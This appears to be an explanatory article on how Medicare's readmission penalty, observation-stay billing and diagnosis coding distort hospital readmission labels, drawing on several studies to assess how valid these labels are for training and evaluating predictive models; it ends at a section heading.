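# Outcome labels recorded by institutions that are paid or penalised on them: how far they stay valid for training and evaluating AI

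## How does a penalised hospital record become a training label?

An outcome label is the recorded answer against which developers train or test a machine-learning model, such as whether a patient returned to hospital or a pupil passed an exam. Developers usually take these labels from the records of the hospital or school that dealt with the person, and some of those institutions gain or lose money depending on what the records contain. A large, well-documented example is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) in the United States. Since October 2012, it has reduced Medicare payments to hospitals when too many of their patients return within 30 days of going home. Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. The program uses hospital billing records, which developers also use to build models that predict which patients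 will return.

### One return, two labels

Suppose a woman of 78 goes home after five days in hospital with heart failure. On day 12 she cannot breathe lying down, and an ambulance brings her back. She spends a night and most of the next day on the cardiology ward, on a drip to clear the fluid from her lungs, and goes home again. A doctor has to sign an order classifying the second stay as either inpatient or observation. The hospital bills Medicare for an admission if the stay is inpatient and for outpatient care if it is observation. The bed and the drip may be the same in both cases. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (Sheehy, Locke and colleagues, 2023) points out that observation stays commonly take place on ordinary wards, where nothing distinguishes them from inpatient stays. The patient may notice the difference only later, because observation falls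 under another part of her insurance and gives her no cover for a nursing facility afterwards.

Suppose a data team wants a model to flag patients who are likely to return to hospital. The team uses Medicare claims to make one row for each discharge. Each row contains facts the hospital had on the day, such as age, diagnoses and earlier stays. The last column is 1 if an inpatient claim follows within 30 days and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit that column as closely as possible. The woman's row therefore ends in a 1 with the inpatient order but a 0 with the observation order, even though nothing about her is different.

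The true outcome is what happened to the patient, such as being back in a hospital bed on day 12. The recorded outcome, or label, is the institution's entry for that event, which the developer treats as the right answer. The two agree most of the time. But a label of 0 means only that no countable admission followed, so patients with quite different outcomes can receive it.

| First stay | Within 30 days | Back in a hospital bed? | Label |
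|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | Unplanned inpatient admission | Yes | 1 |
| Inpatient | Observation stay on the same ward | Yes | 0 |
| Inpatient | Admission for an operation planned in advance | Yes | 0 |
| Inpatient | Emergency department visit, home the same evening | No | 0 |
| Inpatient | Death at home | No | 0 |
| Observation | Unplanned inpatient admission | Yes | No row |

If the hospital billed the first stay as observation, Medicare has no discharge from which to count 30 days, so the return is missing from the dataset rather than mislabelled in it. Sheehy and colleagues estimate that, for the conditions the HRRP targets, nearly one in five 30-day rehospitalisations go uncounted for one of these reasons. Developers can build a broader label by including observation claims, but those who want to forecast the event that costs the hospital money have good reason to copy Medicare's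 definition.

### Other kinds of bad label

Random label error is the most familiar problem with this kind of data. A clerk mistypes a discharge date or a claim goes missing, for reasons unrelated to the patient or the hospital. If clerks lose one readmission claim in fifty, regardless of the patient, a model trained on the data will slightly underestimate everyone's risk. It will still tend to rank sicker patients above healthier ones, and chance differences in whose claims are lost will even out with enough records.

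People also change their own data to get a better result from a model, which computer scientists call strategic classification. For example, a loan applicant hears that the lender's model gives higher scores to people with low card balances, and pays off the card a week before applying. This changes an input to the model, but the record of whether the applicant later repays is still accurate, so the lender can retrain on it.

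A penalised hospital can introduce errors into the training label because it records the outcome and its income depends on what it records. It may not know that anyone will later train a model on its records. The errors may be concentrated in the conditions that Medicare penalises, in the years since the penalties began, and in the hospitals with the most to lose. Collecting more data from the same hospitals only adds more of these errors. The hospital also records the diagnoses used as model inputs, so its financial interest can affect both the inputs and the label.

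None of this requires bad faith. A doctor who follows Medicare's guidance on short stays produces the same 0 as a doctor whose finance office has pressured the ward. Sheehy and colleagues think the main problem is appropriate use of observation under rules that Medicare changed. For someone training a model on the column, the motive matters less than whether the gap between record and event varies with the patient, the hospital or the year.

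### How Medicare counts a readmission

The binding rules for counting readmissions are in *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explains them to hospitals in its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*.

The record starts with an index admission, meaning an inpatient stay for one of six conditions or procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. The stay must be at a hospital the programme covers, which in practice means a general acute-care hospital. The programme excludes small rural "critical access" hospitals and Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, according to a briefing by CMS's outreach contractor (Quality Reporting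 Center, 2023). CMS exempts Maryland's hospitals from the payment cuts under a separate agreement with the state.

An inpatient admission within 30 days of discharge counts against the hospital that discharged the patient, even if a different hospital admits them, as long as the programme covers both. The reason for the return does not matter, so if the woman with heart failure comes back with a broken hip, that is also a readmission. This rule prevents a hospital from escaping the count by recording a different diagnosis for the return, but it also means that the label has always mixed avoidable returns with unavoidable ones.

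CMS then removes some planned readmissions, such as a return for a procedure that doctors had scheduled before the patient left. Observation stays are outpatient claims, so they never enter the list of admissions and don't need to be removed separately.

What remains is a yes or no for each index admission, and a developer could stop there. CMS goes on, because a hospital with sicker patients will see more of them again however good its care. Risk adjustment corrects for this. CMS looks at age and at the diagnoses on each patient's claims, chiefly from the year before the index admission, and fits a statistical model in which the log-odds of return depend on those facts and on which hospital discharged the patient:

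log-odds of return = *a*(hospital) + *b* × (age and diagnoses)

Here *a* is a separate number for every hospital, high if patients return more often than their diagnoses would suggest, and *b* stands for a set of weights common to the whole country. CMS then adds up the probabilities for the hospital's own patients twice. With the hospital's own *a*, the sum is the predicted number of readmissions. With the average hospital's *a*, it is the expected number. The quotient is the excess readmission ratio:

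excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

DataGen's *Medicare RRP and HAC* (2023), a briefing for hospitals, gives an example for heart attacks. A hospital with a predicted readmission rate of 20.300% and an expected rate of 19.459% has a ratio of 1.0432, which means about 4% more readmissions than an average hospital would have had with the same patients.

The word "predicted" can mislead because it refers to something that has already happened. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, stresses in *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) that the calculation does not use the observed number of readmissions. The model pulls each hospital's *a* towards the national average, and pulls harder for hospitals with few patients, because five readmissions among thirty discharges may be chance. A small hospital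 can therefore have a ratio near 1 even if its raw readmission rate is well above the national average.

"The readmission rate" can refer to several figures, and a dataset builder has to know which one is in the file. The patient-level label is a 0 or a 1. The HRRP reports the ratio, while the public comparison website gives a risk-standardised rate, as Quality Reporting Center (2023) explained to hospitals that had noticed the mismatch. CMS calculates such a rate by multiplying a ratio of this kind by the national average. Only the patient-level label is unaffected by the diagnosis codes used in risk adjustment, but it still depends on the choice between inpatient and observation status.

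### From the ratio to the fine

A ratio above 1 does not by itself cost the hospital anything. Since fiscal 2019 CMS has compared each hospital with others that serve similar shares of poor patients. The procedure, which Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2025 Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program* (2024) lays out in eight steps, begins by sorting hospitals into five groups of similar size. The sorting variable is the proportion of stays by people who qualify both for Medicare and for full benefits under Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. CMS finds the median ratio in each group for each of the six measures. A measure then adds to a hospital's fine only if the hospital's ratio lies above its group's median and rests on at least 25 discharges. The cut is

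reduction = *N* × sum over measures of (*P*(measure) ÷ *P*(all)) × (ratio − group median)

where *P*(measure) is what Medicare paid in base rates for the hospital's patients with that condition, and *P*(all) is what it paid for all the hospital's inpatients. *N* is a "neutrality modifier", a number close to 1 that keeps Medicare's total savings where they would have been without the peer groups. If the reduction comes out above 3%, CMS applies 3%.

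The hospital in this example and its figures are invented, except for the heart-attack ratio, which comes from DataGen. Medicare has paid the hospital $60 million in base rates over a two-year measurement period, and *N* is 1.

| Measure | Discharges | Base payments | Ratio | Group median | Adds to the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 200 | $2.0m | 1.0432 | 1.0000 | $86,400 |
| Heart failure | 500 | $4.0m | 1.0600 | 1.0050 | $220,000 |
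| Pneumonia | 600 | $4.5m | 0.9700 | 1.0020 | nothing: below the median |
| Bypass surgery | 18 | $0.5m | 1.1000 | 1.0010 | nothing: under 25 discharges |

The hospital is below its group's median on COPD and joint replacement. The contributions total $306,400, or 0.51% of $60 million. CMS therefore multiplies the hospital's base payments by 0.9949 for every fee-for-service Medicare inpatient in the following fiscal year, including patients with conditions that the programme does not measure. The hospital loses about $153,000 on base payments of $30 million a year, and would lose $900,000 at the 3% cap. It receives no bonus for its good result in pneumonia, and that result does not reduce the penalty.

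The same figures can be used to estimate how much a single label adds to the fine. For heart attacks, the hospital has 200 × (20.300% − 19.459%), or 1.7, excess readmissions, which add $86,400 to the fine. Each excess readmission therefore adds about $51,000, roughly five times the $10,000 the hospital receives for an index heart attack admission. This multiplier comes from the penalty formula, which in MedPAC's simplified version multiplies the payment for excess readmissions by one over the national readmission rate. The rarer readmissions are, the more each excess one adds to the fine. For a procedure after which one patient in twenty is readmitted, the multiplier would be about twenty. Because the measurement period moves forward a year at a time, the hospital pays the $51,000 in two halves, over two successive years.

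That price overstates the gain from a single observation order. The model pulls each hospital's result towards the average, so one fewer recorded return lowers the predicted number by less than one. Traditional Medicare also pays the hospital again for a readmission, so a hospital that chooses observation receives an outpatient payment instead of an inpatient one. For a hospital far below its group's median or far above the cap, one label more or less does not change the penalty. The pressure on the record is therefore strong for some measures in some hospitals and absent for others. A developer who pools claims from hundreds of hospitals mixes labels recorded under these different degrees of pressure.

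Hospitals receive their results in advance and have 30 days to query them. They may challenge CMS's calculations, but they may not correct the underlying claims or add new ones, and the law bars administrative and judicial review of the method. The check can catch calculation errors, but it was not designed to catch claims that describe a patient's stay wrongly, and nobody in the process checks those claims with the patient.

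### Four ways the rate can fall

Suppose that another hospital has 1,000 index admissions for heart failure and 200 readmissions, exactly the expected number, and that a few years later its ratio has dropped to 0.90. At least four different histories would produce that figure. (The numbers are plain counts, without the model's pull towards the average.)

| What changed | Index admissions | People who came back | Recorded readmissions | Expected | Ratio |
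|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Fewer returns | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Reclassification | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Coding drift | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 222 | 0.90 |
| Who is counted | 900 | 200 | 160 | 178 | 0.90 |

Congress wanted fewer patients to return to hospital. If nurses phone patients after discharge, someone sorts out their tablets, and 20 people who would have come back stay well at home, the labels are right and the fall in readmissions is real. But the count would be just as low if those 20 people had needed a bed and stayed away.

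Reclassification means putting the same event in a category that the metric does not count. Twenty people return, as before, but the hospital records their stays as observation, so their 20 rows in the dataset are labelled 0 instead of 1.

Coding drift changes the other half of the ratio, the expected number of returns. It is a change over time in the diagnoses hospitals record for equally sick patients, whatever the cause. A new billing form with room for more codes can cause it, and so can upcoding, which is recording more or graver diagnoses than the patient's condition supports, for gain. All 200 returns are still in the record, correctly labelled, but the patients look sicker on paper, so the expected number rises to 222 and the hospital appears to have done better than expected. Coding drift damages the inputs of a model that learns from individual patients, because a diagnosis code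 that used to mark a very ill person now marks a moderately ill one.

CMS's ratio is partly protected from coding drift because the agency refits its model to recent data. If every hospital added codes at the same pace, the model's weights would adjust and the ratios would hardly change, so a hospital gains by coding more than others do. Studies that track the national rate over many years with fixed weights don't make this adjustment, so a general rise in coding appears in them as a fall in risk-adjusted readmissions.

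A change in who is counted can alter the training data while leaving every remaining label correct. In the example, 100 patients no longer have an inpatient index stay, perhaps because the hospital now treats them under observation from the start. They were frailer than their diagnoses suggested, and 40 of them come back, when the model predicted 22. Without them the hospital's figures improve, and their rows are missing from the training data. The effect can also run the other way. Medicare has been removing procedures from the list of those it pays for only as inpatient care, and if the healthiest patients are the first to move to outpatient surgery, the patients still counted will be sicker than before. Sheehy and colleagues cite MedPAC figures showing that inpatient discharges fell 21.8% between 2006 and 2016 while outpatient services grew by 49%.

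Observation status appears in two of these histories because it can hide the return or remove the index admission. Several of these histories can occur at once in the same ward, and the published ratio cannot be used to tell them apart. To do that, someone has to use records that the ratio leaves out to count the patients who came back.

### Where the programme stands

Congress created the HRRP in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and the first payment cuts applied to discharges from October 1, 2012. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of base payments in fiscal 2013 to 2% in 2014 and 3% in 2015, according to KFF's *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*. It has stayed at 3% since.

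For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, CMS is cutting payments to 2,334 hospitals (80%) for readmissions, up from 2,304 (78%) the year before (Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). Most penalties are small. In fiscal 2026, 70.1% of hospitals lost less than 1% of their base payments, 8.1% lost 1% or more, and 21.8% lost nothing (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*).

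The share of hospitals fined is as high as 80% largely because of the rules. MedPAC gave the same explanation for an earlier year's figure, noting that one above-average result out of six was enough for a fine. If each of the six results were an independent coin toss, 98% of hospitals would fail at least one. The actual share is lower because a hospital's results are correlated and many hospitals have too few patients for some of the measures. For the validity of the records, the share of hospitals fined matters more than the average fine, because nearly every large collection of American hospital claims now comes mostly from hospitals that were being fined.

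The fiscal 2027 fines are also the first to draw on data from Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. Leaving their members out of the readmission measures was a modest gap in 2012, when the HRRP began and 27% of beneficiaries were in such plans. By 2022 the share was 48%, according to Sheehy and colleagues, and CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) puts it at more than half. In Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025), the CMS official in charge of the HRRP said that including these members doubles the number of patients in the measures. At the same time, CMS shortened the measurement period from three years to two and rebuilt the risk adjustment around individual diagnosis codes instead of broader groups of them. The FY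 2027 document also adds a measure for sepsis, which will count towards fines from fiscal 2030.

The private plans' patients affect a hospital's ratio but not the payments that CMS multiplies by that ratio. The description of the HRRP data file on CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) indicates that these are still fee-for-service payments. Traditional Medicare pays a hospital separately for a readmission, but most of the private plans do not, so a hospital's reasons for choosing one status or the other depend on who insures the patient.

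With so many changes in one year, the small rise from 78% to 80% is weak evidence about care. The changes also make the published data easy to misread. The fiscal 2026 ratios cover discharges from July 2021 to June 2024, and the fiscal 2027 ratios cover July 2023 to June 2025. Both include the year from July 2023 to June 2024, but they measure a hospital's performance in that year using different definitions of who counts as a patient.

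## How much of the fall in readmissions was patients recorded as under observation?

While Medicare's readmission rate was falling, hospitals were putting more of their returning patients under observation. Since 2016, researchers have argued about whether hospitals did this to escape the penalty, and about how much of the fall remains when observation patients are counted as readmissions.

### Readmissions fell and observation rose

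*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2016), a study from the federal health department, which includes CMS, set the terms of the dispute. It used Medicare claims from 3,387 hospitals between October 2007 and May 2015, covering 7.2 million index stays for the three conditions that the HRRP penalised first (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the "target conditions") and 45.5 million for other conditions. For each hospital and month, the team calculated the share of discharged patients who had an inpatient readmission within 30 days and the share who had an observation stay, and adjusted both for age and diagnoses.

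Readmissions after a stay for a target condition fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while observation stays after the same discharges rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. For other conditions, readmissions fell from 15.3% to 13.1% and observation stays rose from 2.5% to 4.2%.

The team then fitted trend lines whose slope could change in March 2010, when Congress passed the law, and in October 2012, when the penalties began. The table gives the monthly trends for the target conditions. Multiplying each trend by the number of months in its period (30, 30 and 32) gives the approximate change in percentage points.

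| Period | Readmissions per month | Observation per month | Readmissions, whole period | Observation, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | −0.017 | +0.020 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Law passed, no penalties yet | −0.103 | +0.025 | −3.1 | +0.8 |
| Penalties in force | −0.005 | +0.033 | −0.2 | +1.1 |

Nearly all of the fall in readmissions came in the 30 months after the law passed. Observation stays were already rising before then, and the rise did not speed up significantly when it passed. Even if every additional observation stay in those 30 months replaced a readmission, this would account for only about a quarter of the fall. But after October 2012, observation stays grew by several times as much as readmissions fell.

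Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge*, found much the same for the later years. They followed 3.0 million stays for the target conditions from January 2012 to September 2015 and counted every return to hospital. Each month, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges and observation stays rose by 0.022, offsetting almost all of the fall. Emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home also rose by 0.023, so total returns rose while the official readmission rate fell.

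Zuckerman and colleagues nevertheless concluded, mainly from a comparison between hospitals, that observation did not explain the fall in readmissions. If hospitals were relabelling readmissions as observation stays, those with the largest rise in observation should also have had the largest fall in readmissions. Among 2,936 hospitals, the correlation between the two changes from April 2010 to October 2012 was close to zero (−0.03, P = 0.07). MedPAC reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

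A correlation like this can miss a large shift. Suppose that, for every hundred patients discharged, every hospital in the country placed one returning patient under observation instead of readmitting them. The national readmission rate would fall by a point as a result, but the correlation would be zero because all hospitals had shifted by the same amount. Chance also hides the pattern. The average hospital discharged about 25 patients a month with a target condition, so one readmission more or less changes its monthly rate by four points, more than the national rate fell in the whole period. The comparison also stops in October 2012, just as the penalties began.

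In *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2016), an exchange of letters in the same journal, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues objected that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 percentage points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. Zuckerman and colleagues had suggested that observation was rising because hospitals were confused about which inpatient stays Medicare's auditors would accept. Woolhandler and colleagues doubted that this confusion could keep growing for so many years while hospitals gave up billions in payments.

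### The recount

Zuckerman's team and MedPAC had looked for observation stays only when patients returned to hospital, not when an observation stay replaced the index admission. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, counted both.

The researchers drew a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 2008 to 2015. After exclusions, it contained 8,944,295 stays, about 1.4 million of them for the three target conditions. They compared the 15 months before the law with the period from October 2012 to the end of 2015, when the penalties were in force. To estimate the programme's effect, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among patients with the target conditions with the change among patients whose conditions were not penalised. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the programme,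 so the researchers left out 18 conditions whose earlier trends did not match.

Under Medicare's definition, the readmission rate for target conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, from 22.14% to 20.65%. When observation stays were counted both as index stays and as returns to hospital, the rate fell by less than half as much, 0.66 points, from 23.32% to 22.66%.

The programme's apparent effect also disappeared. Under Medicare's definition, target conditions had improved by 0.35 points more than other conditions (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.59), or about 40,000 fewer hospitalisations a year. In the full recount, they improved by 0.10 points less than other conditions, and the interval for the difference (−0.14 to 0.33) includes zero.

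These falls are smaller than the 3.7 points in Zuckerman's study partly because Sabbatini and colleagues compared averages over several years, whereas Zuckerman's team compared the first year with the last. Sabbatini's team also used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, because Medicare began allowing more during the study period.

### How a small category can halve the fall

Observation stays never reached 5% of hospital stays for the target conditions in this sample, but they could still account for much of the fall in readmissions because that fall was also small. The change in observation stays should therefore be compared with the change in readmissions.

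Take 1,000 hospital stays for target conditions, using Sabbatini and colleagues' figures before risk adjustment. In the period before the law, 223 of them led to an inpatient return and 17 to an observation return. Once the penalties were in force, the numbers were 201 and 29. Twenty-nine patients in a thousand is not many. But readmissions had fallen by 22 and observation returns had risen by 12, more than half as much. The number who came back under either status fell by only 13, from 236 to 223. (A few patients came back under both, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

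Hospitals might once have sent some of those 12 patients home from the emergency department rather than admitting them, so the recount cannot show how many readmissions hospitals relabelled. It measures the fall in returns to a hospital bed, which is the true outcome.

Sabbatini and colleagues also ran a version that counted observation stays as returns after an inpatient index stay, but not as index stays. Comparing it with the other two versions shows where the effect comes from. All figures are percentage-point changes from the period before the law to the penalty period.

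| What counts | Target conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient returns after inpatient stays (Medicare's definition) | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Inpatient or observation returns after inpatient stays | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Inpatient or observation returns after either kind of stay | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

For the target conditions, counting returns under observation as readmissions shrinks the fall from 1.48 percentage points to 0.72. Also counting observation stays as index stays shrinks it slightly further, to 0.66. Most of the distortion in the trend therefore comes from rows a developer already has, in which the patient returned to a hospital bed but the label is 0, rather than from the observation index stays missing from the data.

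When observation counts only as a return, target conditions still improve by 0.31 points more than other conditions. That advantage disappears only in the last row, mostly because the fall for other conditions grows from 0.42 points to 0.76. Observation rose from 14.1% to 21.3% of hospital stays for other conditions, and about 14% of patients come back after observation, compared with 19% after an inpatient stay. This shift lowers the average return rate by nearly 0.4 points even if no patient's risk has changed.

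The recount corrects the readmission rate if hospitals would previously have admitted the additional observation patients, because the inpatient-only rate had come to exclude these healthier patients. If those patients would have gone home from the emergency department, the recount distorts the rate by diluting it with people who were never part of it. Sabbatini and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison conditions that rarely led to observation, which excluded typical observation cases such as chest pain and fainting. The results were nearly identical, so dilution is unlikely to be the main explanation.

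One finding in favour of the programme held up in the full recount. After Congress passed the law, readmissions for target conditions began to fall faster, by an additional 0.41 points a year on Medicare's definition and 0.39 in the recount. Recording patients as under observation therefore cannot explain the faster fall, which had ended by the time hospitals were paying penalties.

### Did the penalty cause the shift?

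"Gaming" would mean that a hospital chose observation to avoid the penalty. Researchers can look for this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who return just before and just after the 30-day limit. A readmission on day 30 counts against the hospital and one on day 31 does not, but the patients are practically the same. If staff were using observation to protect the hospital's rate, its use should drop suddenly after day 30.

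Albritton, Belnap and Savitz applied this method twice to patients who had been in hospital with heart failure. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program On Readmission* (2018) found no drop in observation use after the cutoff across all hospitals. But at hospitals that had escaped a penalty, observation use was 5.4% higher just before the cutoff than just after it. If that difference is relative and holds for the whole 30 days, it amounts to one or two of the 29 observation returns per 1,000 stays in Sabbatini's data.

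Their earlier paper, *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017), examined the length of 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals, since a hospital could also avoid a readmission by keeping someone under observation for longer. Again they found no difference between stays just before and just after day 30, either overall or at penalised hospitals. At hospitals without a penalty, stays just before day 30 were about one hour longer (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9 hours). That result was not significant when they used more flexible models or only patients closer to day 30, so it is weak evidence.

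The signs of avoidance appear at hospitals that were not paying a penalty, perhaps because these hospitals had worked harder to reduce readmissions in every way, including avoidance. Another possible explanation is that successful avoidance moves a hospital into the unpenalised group, so sorting hospitals by penalty partly sorts them by avoidance.

The design detects only decisions that change at day 30, and those depend on someone on the ward knowing how many days have passed since the patient's last discharge. A hospital that began putting most short-stay patients under observation, regardless of when they were last discharged, would show no jump at day 30.

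Decisions in the emergency department seem to have responded to the penalty. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) studied Medicare patients in California, Florida and New York who came back to an emergency department within 30 days. For those whose first stay was for a target condition, the chance of readmission fell from 65.8% to 64.8% after the penalties began, while for other patients it did not change. There was no significant fall among patients who came back on days 31 to 45, when a readmission no longer counts. Observation stays did not drive the result. For any patients who went home instead, a label of 0 (not readmitted) is correct, whether or not going home was good for them.

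Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the 2022 recount, examined whether the programme had increased the use of observation in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*. In 7.2 million hospitalisations, observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the target conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for a comparison group. After the penalties began, the target group's share grew faster by 0.02 percentage points a month, a statistically significant difference that would add up to only about half a point in two years. For COPD, which joined the programme later, observation rose from 8.4% to 11.9% of stays, much more than in its comparison group, but the difference in trend was not significant. Whether the hospital had been penalised in 2013 also made no difference.

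Wright and colleagues used a design better suited to index stays than to returns, although they considered the question closed. They grouped each stay by its own diagnosis, but the HRRP counts a return for any reason. A heart failure patient who comes back with chest pain can cost the hospital money, but the second stay falls outside the target group. If hospitals were shifting such patients into observation, part of the shift would appear in the comparison group and make the programme's effect look smaller.

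They also argued that hospitals would not gain financially from gaming the measure. Recording a stay as observation can reduce the hospital's payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of Medicare patient revenue. This is a good argument against using observation for patients in general, but it is weaker for returning patients at a hospital just over the penalty threshold, where one excess readmission can cost several times what Medicare pays for an admission. Some hospitals therefore had a reason to relabel particular patients, even if most did not.

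### Auditors and the two-midnight rule

Hospitals had another financial reason to use observation, which applied to every condition. Medicare generally pays more for a short inpatient stay than for a similar outpatient one, and MedPAC's *Hospital short-stay policy issues* (2015) describes these inpatient stays as highly profitable. They were an obvious target for Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, private firms that review hospital claims and keep a percentage of what they recover. If an auditor decided an inpatient stay had been unnecessary, Medicare took the payment back.

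*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) traced how hospitals responded to the audits. In 2011 the auditors began reviewing whether inpatient stays were necessary, and the payments they reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. At the peak they reclaimed about $1 million a year per hospital, when the average hospital earned $32 million from Medicare inpatients. The readmission penalty was capped at 1% of base payments in its first year, or roughly a third of the amount reclaimed per hospital.

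Auditors choose the claims that look most doubtful, so heavily audited hospitals differ from others to begin with. Shi therefore compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of the borders between audit regions, where one region's audit firm was more aggressive than the other's. When the share of admissions under audit rose by one percentage point, hospitals admitted 2% fewer inpatients. They cut mostly short stays and diagnoses with a high rate of payment errors, and admissions stayed lower after auditing eased. This is stronger evidence of cause than any in the dispute about the penalty. It also answers the objection in the 2016 letter, since the risk of an audit gave hospitals a reason to prefer observation even if they weren't confused.

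In October 2013 Medicare tried to settle which stays should be inpatient. Under the two-midnight rule, inpatient payment is appropriate if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care over at least two midnights. In an example American Medical News (2013) gave before the rule took effect, Medicare would presume that a 46-hour stay from 1 a.m. on Monday to 11 p.m. on Tuesday was outpatient, because it included only one midnight, while a 26-hour stay from 11 p.m. on Monday to 1 a.m. on Wednesday would count as inpatient because it included two.

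Shi used the rule as a second test. Someone who reaches the emergency department just after midnight waits almost a full day for the first midnight that counts, so admitting them carries a higher risk of an audit than admitting someone who arrived a little earlier. After the rule came in, hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. For those of middling severity, the chance of admission fell by up to 25%. They were no more likely to come back to hospital within 30 days, so the change does not seem to have harmed them.

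Researchers disagree about how much effect the two-midnight rule had nationally. Poon, Wallis and colleagues, in *Medicare Two-Midnight Rule Accelerated Shift To Observation Stays*, concluded that it sped up a shift already under way. Short inpatient stays fell by 2 per 1,000 beneficiaries as soon as the rule took effect, and outpatient stays rose by 1.8, according to a summary in Chief Healthcare Executive's *It could be time to rethink the two-midnight rule, study suggests*. Wright and colleagues found no significant change in the trend in observation use around the time the rule took effect.

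The timing makes these causes hard to separate in a national trend. Congress passed the readmissions law in 2010, the auditors turned to short stays in 2011, the penalties began in 2012 and the two-midnight rule followed in 2013. But the audits and the rule apply to all conditions, while the penalty is calculated from a few target conditions. Observation rose at similar rates for target and other conditions, as we would expect if audits and general changes in care were the main causes.

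Sabbatini and colleagues compared readmissions for the target conditions at hospitals covered by the HRRP and hospitals exempt from it. Readmissions fell by about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. The two groups of hospitals differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the exact size of any effect. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty caused most of the fall, whether through better care or relabelling.

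### Motive and label

The penalty may still have caused some of the rise in observation. In Zuckerman's data, observation returns after October 2012 grew faster for target conditions than for others, by 0.010 points a month. That comes to about 0.3 points by May 2015, out of a total rise of 1.1. If the penalty caused the whole difference, and hospitals treated other patients as they would have anyway, it accounts for about a quarter of the increase in those years. This estimate leaves out any change that hospitals made for all patients in response to the penalty. Sheehy and colleagues also allow, in their 2023 commentary, that national data could conceal what individual hospitals did. It is therefore reasonable to suspect some hospitals of gaming the penalty, although "gaming" describes the national trend poorly.

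The label is wrong by the same amount whatever the reason a returning patient was recorded as under observation. Sabbatini's figures allow a rough estimate of how the error grew. Before the law, 23.44% of patients discharged from an inpatient stay for a target condition returned to a hospital bed within 30 days, and 22.14% returned as inpatients. The other 1.30% had only an observation stay, so about 5.5% of the patients who returned were labelled 0 (not readmitted). That share rose to 9.1% in the penalty period. If we also include returns after an initial observation stay, the uncounted share rose from about 7% before the law to about 13%.

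Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021) found a higher number in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations*. In all traditional Medicare claims for January to November 2014, 155,553 of 876,033 returns for HRRP conditions, or 18%, were missing from the programme's count. The share for all diagnoses was 23%. Their set of conditions includes COPD, for which observation is more common. They also seem to define the conditions more broadly, because they counted 3.8 million index stays in 11 months, while Zuckerman's team counted 0.9 million a year for three of the four conditions. The 18% figure may therefore be too high for the HRRP's own, narrower list.

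In their breakdown of the pairs of stays in which at least one was observation, 53% were an inpatient stay followed by observation. A developer can correct those labels by adding outpatient claims to the file. Another 34% were observation followed by an inpatient stay, and 13% were two observation stays. To recover these pairs, the developer has to add index stays that Medicare's definition leaves out.

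The omission has continued since. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, counted 11,633 returns within 30 days of an inpatient stay for an HRRP condition at one Wisconsin hospital network between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 72.7% were inpatient readmissions, 7.5% were observation stays and 19.8% were emergency visits. Excluding the emergency visits, about 9% of the returns were observation stays, close to the national figure from Sabbatini's data.

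These missing returns are systematic errors. Shi's results mean that a patient's chance of inpatient status depended on the hour of arrival and on which audit firm covered the region, both unrelated to how ill the patient was. Wadhera and colleagues found that observation returns grew faster among non-white patients (0.029 per 100 discharges a month) than among white patients (0.021). In the readmission label, that difference looks like a greater improvement for non-white patients, although part of it is only a change in how hospitals recorded their returns.

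## How did diagnosis coding and patient mix change the risk-adjusted rate?

Most published readmission trends are risk-adjusted, so they would not settle how far readmissions fell even if they counted every return to a hospital bed. Even if care stays the same, a risk-adjusted rate falls when hospitals record more diagnoses for the same patients and rises when patients become sicker in ways that aren't coded.

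### How extra codes lower the rate

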